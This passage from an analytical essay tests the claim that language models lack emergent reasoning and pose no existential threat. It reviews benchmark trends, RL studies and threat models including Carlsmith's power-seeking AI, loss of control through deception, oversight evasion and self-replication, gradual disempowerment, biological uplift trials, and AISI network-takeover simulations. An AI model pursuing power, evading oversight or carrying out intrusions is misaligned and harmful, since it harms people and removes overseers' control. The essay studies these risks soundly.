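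Scores in mathematics have risen similarly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a problem set from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4. Epoch AI had found errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50. The errors probably lowered the early scores, but they can't explain a rise of more than 90 points.

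A defender of P1 could answer that developers had trained these models on mathematics. Bonial and colleagues give the example of chess, where a program trained to play can beat any person without being able to reason generally. The distinction between trained skill and general reasoning is reasonable, but it applies less well to ARC-AGI-3, whose games are meant to be new to the player.

### How long a task a model can finish

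METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It gives models and people the same tasks and records how long the people take. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may itself take more or less than an hour, and it can't necessarily do everything a person could do in an hour.

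*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, puts the time horizon of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are fairly consistent, since growth at that rate over the thirteen months between GPT-5 and Astra would turn 214 minutes into about 44 hours.

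METR has acknowledged that such figures are uncertain. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling choice and lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks were long enough. It has since added much longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

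The same update contains some of the best recent evidence that limits remain. METR included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference between these results and the gains on verifiable tasks, because a program can check a proof or run a set of tests but can't easily check whether a research direction was worth choosing.

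Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons overstate what models can do at work for much the same reason. Benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, so they leave out messy ones. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam calls the capabilities impressive but disputes the size and speed of the gains. He gives no reason to think that the models of 2026 share the limits of GPT-3.

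Other sceptics have argued that progress is slowing. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calculates that annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose about fivefold. But no model can score above 100% on MMLU, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. On newer tests that still had room for improvement, scores rose steeply in the year after he wrote.

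He also wrote that nobody had observed AI systems improving themselves in a sustained way. That may still be true, but it is less certain than it was. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a heavily redacted study of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

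Newer models have also come out since Astra's tests in September. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place on a widely used index of model performance. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, but it matches METR's results on judgement tasks. It also fits poorly with P2, which implies that the hard problems would be the obstacle.

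### Context-directed extrapolation

Bonial and colleagues have the most developed theory of why limits should remain, which they call context-directed extrapolation. In this theory, training gives a model priors, which are expectations based on its training data. The prompt picks out the priors relevant to the task, and the model extends them to the new case. An instruction can pick out priors in place of examples, as in implicit in-context learning. If the prompt picks out the wrong priors, or the training data contained nothing relevant, the model hallucinates.

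The theory allows for much more than repetition. Researchers have found that models given strings of random tokens in which A is followed by B will continue with B when A comes up again. Memory can't explain this, because the strings were random. Models can also learn from a few examples to label film reviews "Foo" and "Bar" instead of positive and negative. In a later version of the paper, Bonial and colleagues add that a model can use an invented verb correctly in new sentences when given its definition, and that instruction-tuned models can solve logical deduction problems without examples.

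They think that all of this still depends on training data. Their best evidence is that models do worse on the random strings when the tokens are rare in that data. A general procedure for copying patterns should work equally well on rare and common tokens.

The theory predicts that a model will do worse when a change to a familiar task makes the training data less useful, even if the logic stays the same. It also predicts that the model's success will depend on how well the prompt picks out the relevant priors, and that the model will keep hallucinating where the data is thin. Evidence against the theory would have to show a model succeeding at a task that it couldn't have solved from memory, with no plausible way to explain the success as extrapolation guided by the prompt.

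The condition about memory is hard to check because companies keep their training data secret, but a benchmark of private, unfamiliar games comes close to testing it. The condition about extrapolation is a bigger problem because Bonial and colleagues don't specify how far a model can extrapolate. If working out the rules of a new game counts as extrapolation, it is hard to think of a success that wouldn't count.

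ARC-AGI-3 might have forced them to choose, but their October 2026 revision limits the theory to text-only LLMs. A model that plays a game move by move and learns from what happens is an agent, which the theory no longer covers, so Astra's scores don't refute the revised theory. But this also means the theory no longer supports P2 for the systems that most worry people.

The original version, from May 2025, drew broader conclusions about safety. Its abstract called LLMs' reasoning capabilities "predictable, controllable" and not infinitely scalable with more training, and said this allayed fears of agency emerging uncontrollably. The body went further, claiming that LLMs would "never gain 'agency'" through in-context learning because what they do is always limited to the examples a user supplies. But a few lines near the end excluded agentic AI and denied that all future AI would be harmless.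 The revision includes that exclusion when it states the claim's scope, where readers are much less likely to miss it.

### Familiar tasks with a twist

The prediction about altered tasks has good support from older models. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the model has to rearrange coloured blocks into a given pattern. Bonial and colleagues cite experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4 found a working plan for 35.6% of problems, against 78% for people without special training. The researchers then replaced phrases such as "blue block" with unrelated words, without changing the structure of the problems. GPT-4's success rate fell to 0% without an example and 2% with one.

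Wu and colleagues found smaller but consistent drops in performance when they moved arithmetic from base 10 to base 9, or asked models to reason from premises that contradict common sense. The models still did better than chance. Such a drop shows that a model relies on familiarity, but not that it lacks a general method, since most people who can add would also make more mistakes in base 9. The collapse on disguised Blocksworld is stronger evidence that models lack a general method.

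A third case is social reasoning. On a test of spotting a faux pas, such as telling a host you dislike apple pie when they have just baked one, children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82 and the best model scored 0.4. Yet models pass the Sally-Anne test, which also requires tracking what somebody doesn't know but is widely described on the web.

The best model on the faux pas test was a version of Flan-T5, which was small even in 2023. Bonial and colleagues say that the shortcomings persist in the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but these date from 2024 and January 2025. However, Shojaee and colleagues cite later work by Valmeekam and colleagues as showing that o1 improved significantly on earlier models at planning puzzles. Results this old are weak evidence about Astra, which scored over a hundred times as much on unfamiliar games as the best model six months earlier.

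### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The researchers ran each model 25 times on each puzzle at each size, mainly using DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, with o3-mini for some comparisons.

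On small puzzles, models that did not write out long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, though most had plenty of their output allowance left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, even though they then only had to follow its steps.

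*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blames the test for the models' failures. One of its objections, that Shojaee and colleagues marked models as failing on puzzles with no solution, is plainly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, and the test included six or more pairs with a boat for three, which is impossible. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1.

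Under the same condition, three pairs can cross in a boat that holds two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that version too. The solution takes only 11 moves, but the model could not get past the fourth, although it solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, context-directed extrapolation would predict these failures.

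Lawsen also argues that the models hit limits on answer length, but his own figures don't support this very well. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, while most models failed before nine. He suggests that the models chose to stop early, and quotes one that cut off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long".

A simpler explanation is that small errors add up, as they do in multi-digit arithmetic. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 2,550 tokens. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect solution about 8% of the time, or about 77% of the time at 99.99% accuracy. If so, a modest gain in reliability would let models solve much longer puzzles. But accumulated errors can't fully explain the collapse, because Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks and after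 move 100 with ten.

When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they were nearly always right, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. This shows that a model can produce the algorithm, which is common on the web, but not that it can carry out the steps itself. For an agent that can run the program, the difference hardly matters. I think this is the most important point in the exchange, because it means that a system built around a model need not share the model's real weaknesses.

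Feedback alone may not be enough to overcome these limits. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) again reports limits on the Tower of Hanoi, with up to eight disks, in an agentic setting. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025 or earlier. Researchers do not seem to have published results on the same puzzles for the leading models of 2026.

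### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested P2 more directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from several families with versions trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and solved some problems that the trained models no longer could. Yue and colleagues concluded that all the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models.

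If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that succeeds 1% of the time would have about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raised p from 1% to 90% would make the model far more useful, but would only raise pass@256 from about 92% to nearly 100%.

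A high pass@k can also include luck. Researchers often make these comparisons with problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In 256 random guesses at a problem, the chance of getting the right answer at least once is about 23%, so researchers have to check the working as well as the answer.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their result does little to support P2. It implies that the base model has more ability than Lu and colleagues allowed, and that training then makes that ability reliable. Long tasks require reliability because a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Reinforcement learning could therefore let models finish longer tasks without teaching them any new kind of step.

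Some evidence also suggests that the result doesn't hold everywhere. Shojaee and colleagues gave the thinking and ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same total amount of text to work with. The two did about equally well on an older set of maths problems, but the thinking version did better on newer competition problems and on medium-sized puzzles. This comparison isn't quite the same, because the ordinary version is not a base model.

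*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way past the limit. The researchers used repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the edge of what a base model could solve, gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. Both one-attempt scores and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the teacher supplied new patterns of reasoning, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can discover them alone, but it does suggest that developers can extend a base model's limits by adding outside guidance.

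Neither study answers the question for the leading systems, because the comparison requires the base version of a model, which OpenAI did not release even for GPT-4. Another approach is to test what models can do when they must answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models under this condition, cites a January 2026 post in which Ryan Greenblatt reports that recent LLMs can combine two or three facts this way. So they can do at least some multi-step inference without written steps to guide them.

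### How much a failed test should reassure

Suppose someone puts the chance that later AI systems become dangerous at 10%, a figure used here only for illustration, and today's weaker models then pass a safety test by showing no sign of the dangerous ability. How far the estimate should fall depends on q, the probability that today's models would pass even if later ones will be dangerous. If today's models would certainly pass when later systems will be safe, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9).

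If q is 90%, the estimate falls only to about 9%, because the models would probably have passed either way. If q is 20%, it falls to about 2%. The same test result can therefore be nearly worthless or very reassuring depending on q, which can't be determined from the result alone.

For the 2024 experiments, q was probably high, because GPT-3 had none of the later additions and could easily have lacked an ability that later systems would have. ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a missing ability can appear. Tests of the best models in March 2026 would have found almost no ability to master an unfamiliar game, and a forecast for September based on them would have been badly wrong. A test of the strongest current agents, with generous limits on their working and a suitable harness, should have a lower q, at least for systems that arrive soon afterwards.

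The large number of experiments adds less evidence than it would if they were independent. Ten independent tests with a q of 90% each would lower the estimate from 10% to just under 4%. But the more than 1,000 experiments are far from independent, because they were run on 20 models that all predate reasoning models. If those models were too early to show the ability, every experiment would have missed it.

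## Which catastrophic threats depend on emergent reasoning?

P3 is the claim that an existential threat from LLMs would have to come from hazardous abilities that emerge unpredictably. If P3 is false, LLMs could still contribute to a catastrophe even if P1 and P2 are true, because the danger might come from abilities that developers expected or from how people use the models.

### Unpredictable, hazardous and unprompted

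A latent hazardous ability would have three properties: it is unpredictable, it could do great harm, and the model exercises it without being asked. An ability can have any one of these properties without the others. Hindu knowledge was one of the few unpredictable abilities that Lu and colleagues found in GPT-3, and it is harmless. Some base models add answer choices that nobody requested, which is also harmless.

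P3 depends on whether an ability can be hazardous even when it is predictable and the model uses it only on request. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) gives an example from outside language models. Researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than known weapons. The system did what the researchers asked, which required no general reasoning.

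Language models' skill at hacking is another example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models find and exploit security weaknesses. From the results it calculates a time horizon like METR's, but for an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The ability is plainly hazardous, but it was growing along a trend and the models were following instructions.

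However, an ability that improves with every model can still arrive sooner than the people preparing for it expected. Three months before the 4.7-month estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. The earlier estimate implies about 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the later one about 5.9-fold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends.

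CSET points out that unpredictable abilities leave less time for precautions. But even if developers and governments saw a dangerous ability coming two years ahead, whether it led to a catastrophe would depend on what they did in that time, which tests of GPT-3 can't predict.

Lu and colleagues may have meant something narrower than P3, since they could address the worry about hidden abilities without discussing every route to catastrophe. If so, their paper supports only the conclusion that LLMs pose no existential threat from hidden abilities, which is a much weaker claim than C1.

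### An argument about prompting

In an online discussion of the paper's 2023 preprint, one commenter argued that the finding should make people more concerned. If most of the apparently new abilities come from in-context learning, people can bring them out with better prompts, and existing models probably have other undiscovered abilities. The commenter therefore expected powerful AI sooner, but also thought this would give people stronger means of control.

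One of the paper's authors replied that the paper was about existential threats from latent hazardous abilities, and that its results gave no reason to think models could plan and reason independently of what their prompts required. The author agreed that the abilities depended on prompts and that people could easily use models to produce fake news or spam. But the author said that the tasks models can solve are not really emergent, and that this would remain true of any new tasks they were found to solve. The commenter accepted that models would not "wake up on their own".

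The author and the commenter were mostly talking about different properties. The author denied that models act unprompted, while the commenter worried about what people could get models to do. Both could be right, and the author's reply doesn't address the worry about access.

The point about new tasks also makes P3 harder to defend. If no ability a model turns out to have can count as emergent, then the ability to explain how to start an epidemic would not count either, yet it would be no less dangerous for being called in-context learning.

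The author also argued that in-context learning improves predictably with scale, and so doesn't imply unknowable abilities such as deception or planning. But predicting that models will get better at using prompts doesn't show which tasks they will then be able to do. A school may know that a pupil's reading is improving steadily without knowing when the pupil will first understand a legal contract.

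### Power-seeking by a misaligned system

Whether P1 would remove a threat depends on the abilities the threat requires. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks one threat model into six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
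2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
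6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Advanced capability here means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. A system has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if it can also predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people switching it off, and uses those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board.

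According to P1, LLMs lack these kinds of ability. If P1 also held for every system that people could build by 2070, the argument's first premise would be false. Carlsmith gave that premise a probability of 65% and the whole argument about 5%, though he raised the overall figure to over 10% in 2022. His original figures give the other five premises a combined probability of about 8% if the first is true. Someone who found P1 and P2 persuasive might put the first premise at 10%, which would reduce the total to about 0.8%. Carlsmith thought that going below 10% on the first premise would be strangely confident.

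The argument doesn't require the abilities to emerge unpredictably. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems that plan: planning is useful, it may be part of the most efficient way to develop systems for valuable tasks, and it may be a by-product of sophistication. Only in the third case would planning resemble a latent hazardous ability. If developers train models to plan, as they now do to meet demand for agents, the ability isn't hidden.

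Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner even if it has no objectives until somebody prompts it with a task. He excludes a model that only writes a business plan on request, because the model isn't using the plan to achieve anything. But he allows that several parts that don't plan individually could form a planner together. His argument might therefore apply to an agent built around an LLM but not to an LLM that only produces text.

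Carlsmith also gives some support to a weaker version of P3. He argues that a system that doesn't seek power may do a lot of damage, but that people would probably notice and contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but unlike a power-seeking system, it doesn't resist being cleaned up. So an accidental catastrophe on an existential scale probably requires a system that can plan. P3 would be fairly plausible if it were limited to such accidents, but people might also cause a catastrophe deliberately, or drift into one without any system resisting them.

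### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) takes a broader view, listing seven abilities that could contribute to loss of control: acting autonomously on long-term plans, deceiving people, inferring what people believe, situational awareness (such as recognising a test), evading oversight, persuasion, and self-replication. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reworks Carlsmith's premises, replacing strategic awareness with situational awareness.

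P1 would rule out long-term planning and probably the more sophisticated ways of evading oversight. It wouldn't clearly rule out persuasion, since a model might persuade people through language skill alone. Bengio and colleagues think a system would have to combine several of these abilities over a long period. It could hardly do that without planning, so P1 would prevent most of the scenarios they have in mind if it were true of agents.

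An AI system can develop a propensity to cause harm without advanced reasoning. Somebody might instruct it to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. A system can also learn the wrong goal by accident. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

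Opportunity depends mainly on people's decisions. Bengio and colleagues consider how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A system that can rent cloud computers has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot doesn't. Competition may push companies to grant AI more access and spend less on safeguards, even if every new ability appears when predicted.

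In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Agents still consistently failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That finding is already dated, because METR's time horizons have grown so much since then. The assessment's self-replication figures come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were already old models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak on current evidence, but attributes this to immature evaluations rather than low risk.

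### Gradual disempowerment

Bengio and colleagues distinguish this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI so much that they no longer steer important parts of society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that passive loss of control could end in an existential catastrophe without a sudden jump in AI ability or any AI system seeking power.

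They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do because people influence them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaced most workers, households would lose their main source of income, and strikes would lose their force. A firm that insisted on human oversight might lose to faster competitors that did not.

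A government that raised its money by taxing AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make the changes harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people might eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food in an economy that looked rich. Even if people stayed comfortable, through a basic income for example, they consider the permanent loss of influence an enormous loss of human potential. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe is partly a question of values.

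*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many systems and varying levels of competence. Every AI system in this account could be doing what its owner asked. If the account is plausible, it is a clear counterexample to P3.

P1 would still be a serious obstacle to the full version. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI could compete with people at almost any cognitive task. If AI systems couldn't reason, firms and governments would still need people who could, and those people would keep some bargaining power. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related point that such gradual scenarios share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI.

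However, people can also hand decisions to systems that make them badly. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, cited by Bengio and colleagues, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. P1 does not prevent such over-reliance, though over-reliance of this kind falls far short of permanent disempowerment.

Evidence that AI is displacing workers is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that national studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear effect on overall employment. Other research found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. That decline is roughly what the early stages of human disempowerment might look like, but earlier technologies also displaced particular groups of workers without disempowering everyone.

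### Misuse as a route to extinction

Some misuse is an existential risk, although C2 treats the two as separate when it recommends turning from existential threats to misuse. Swoboda and colleagues find two main pathways to human extinction in the literature on AI. In the first, AI systems adopt goals that conflict with human interests. The second consists of accidents and misuse, with biological and chemical weapons as the main concern.

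The two pathways assume very different abilities. Arguments about AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals usually assume human-level intelligence or more. In a biological attack, the attacker already has the goal and can do much of the planning. The model provides expert knowledge, troubleshooting, and advice suited to the attacker's situation. Swoboda and colleagues worry that this could enable more people to attempt an attack.

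Most biological or cyber attacks would probably not be existential. Humanity could recover from a terrible pandemic, and a cyber attack alone seems even less likely to cause extinction. But a deliberately designed pathogen could be worse than a natural one, so the possibility of extinction is hard to dismiss. Misuse can therefore be separated from existential risk reasonably well for fake news, the example in the Bath announcement, but poorly for biological weapons.

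The table shows how P1 would affect each threat model if it were true of agents as well as of LLMs on their own. Bonial and colleagues no longer claim that it is true of agents.

| Threat model | Who intends the harm | Abilities needed | Would P1 block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking by a misaligned system | No person; the system's objectives conflict with people's | Advanced capability, agentic planning, strategic awareness | Yes |
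| Active loss of control | Usually no person, though someone could direct the system to do it | Long-term planning combined with deception, evasion of oversight or self-replication | Mostly |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody | Competence to replace people in most work and decisions | Probably the full version, but not over-reliance |
| Biological attack | The attacker | Expert knowledge, troubleshooting, tailored advice | No, though it would limit the help |
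| Cyber attack | The attacker | Finding and exploiting weaknesses, carrying out many steps | Only full automation |

None of the five threats requires an ability to emerge unpredictably, so P3 is false as stated. P1 matters more than P3 for the first two threats, because a system that can't plan is unlikely to escape control, regardless of how predictable its other abilities are.

### What biological trials have found

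Models do well on written tests of biological knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. These results don't show that a novice with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience.

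Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without LLMs and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone and without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions each.

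Only four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

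So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. It estimated that LLM access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to a considerable benefit. The LLM group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with LLM access than without it.

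The models' weaknesses fit P1 fairly well. They gave good step-by-step instructions but often made mistakes on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It provides much less evidence about newer models or people who already have the skills.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 deals with both. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 is available to the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic provides Mythos 5 without those safeguards to a small number of vetted partners.

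Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon, and a model reaches it if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

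The result closest to CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using LLMs, had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three pairs included a plant-disease specialist. Two of the other three produced plans that were more feasible and of higher scientific quality than those of all three pairs with a specialist. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

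All six pairs used Mythos 5, so nobody knows how well they would have done without it. The time saved is the graders' estimate, and with only six pairs, chance could have affected the ranking. A separate exercise on chemical weapons had a comparison group, but it included only three chemists, while seven used the model.

Reviewers also found that Mythos 5 made arithmetic mistakes, produced over-optimistic plans and stated invented figures as confidently as real ones. It was poor at open-ended exploration and at recovering from critical errors. Someone who accepts P1 could have predicted much of this. Yet Anthropic concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

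A possible explanation is that experts can do the reasoning that the model does badly. In the chemical tests, the model gave more help to users who had more expertise and were better at drawing out its abilities. This is a practical example of the 2023 commenter's worry about prompting. An ability that a model shows only under skilled direction may be more dangerous in the hands of a well-funded weapons programme than in those of novices.

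These judgements are Anthropic's own, and the company has commercial reasons to present its product as both powerful and safe. It rated the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low but very uncertain, and higher than for any of its earlier models. It also thought that a determined state might have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected model, for example by stealing its parameters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same division into public and restricted versions for the September successor.

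### Attacks on computer networks

In a simulation called The Last Ones, AISI tests whether a model can take over a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

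The increase from 16 steps to 22 looks gradual, but the increase from no complete takeovers to three in ten looks sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues would attribute the sudden jump to the all-or-nothing metric, and they would probably be right. But that metric is the relevant one for the network's owner, because an ability that isn't emergent under a smoother measure can still reach the point at which an attack succeeds.

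A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. The later version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI takes this as a sign that abilities can change noticeably between versions of the same model, without a new release to prompt more testing.

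The simulations were easier than many real attacks would be. AISI gave the models access to the network and explicitly directed them to attack it. No defenders tried to stop the models, which faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones. Directing the models to attack doesn't make the test much less realistic for misuse, since a criminal would give the same instruction.

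People have also used models against real targets. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's November 2025 report that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. The account matches GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that month. The percentage is the developer's own estimate, and it isn't obvious how to measure the effort in an intrusion.

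Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a real attack that an AI system carried out entirely by itself. Models still issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Human operators could make up for those failures. If they really had to supply only 10–20% of the effort, the same number of people could run five to ten times as many intrusions, provided nothing else limited them.

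## Does weak reasoning make a model controllable?

P4 is the claim that models without emergent hazardous abilities do only what users direct. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the problem was that Anthropic's models largely did what their users directed. The attackers seem to have directed them quite well, since the models did most of the work. Anthropic hadn't meant anyone to use its models for espionage, so the attackers' control came at the expense of Anthropic's.

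The people responsible for a system need it to follow their instructions, keep within the limits they set, accept correction, and stop when they want it to, which is more than obeying whoever is typing. For example, an email assistant should archive only the messages its owner names, undo the job if she picked the wrong folder, and halt if she presses cancel. P4 is mainly about following instructions, while the phrase "inherently controllable" in the Bath press release covers all four requirements.

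### The case for control by examples

Lu and colleagues describe in-context learning as "user-directable", and their web page says that the absence of emergent reasoning "underscores" users' control. They argue that whoever supplies the examples or the instruction has in effect shown the model what to do, and that the model has no separate ability to form its own plans.

Bonial and colleagues kept this argument in their October 2026 revision. They point out that whoever writes the examples has already found the relevant pattern, so the model only has to continue it. They also argue that prompts can induce many behaviours that look strategic, which leaves less reason to attribute intent or deception to the model.

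A chatbot does nothing until someone prompts it, and the 2024 experiments give no evidence that GPT-3 had aims of its own. Still, a user doesn't determine the answer just by supplying examples. Five labelled film reviews show a model what kind of answer to give, but much of the answer's content comes from its training data. If the prompt leads the model to draw on the wrong part of that data, the model will do something the user never asked for.

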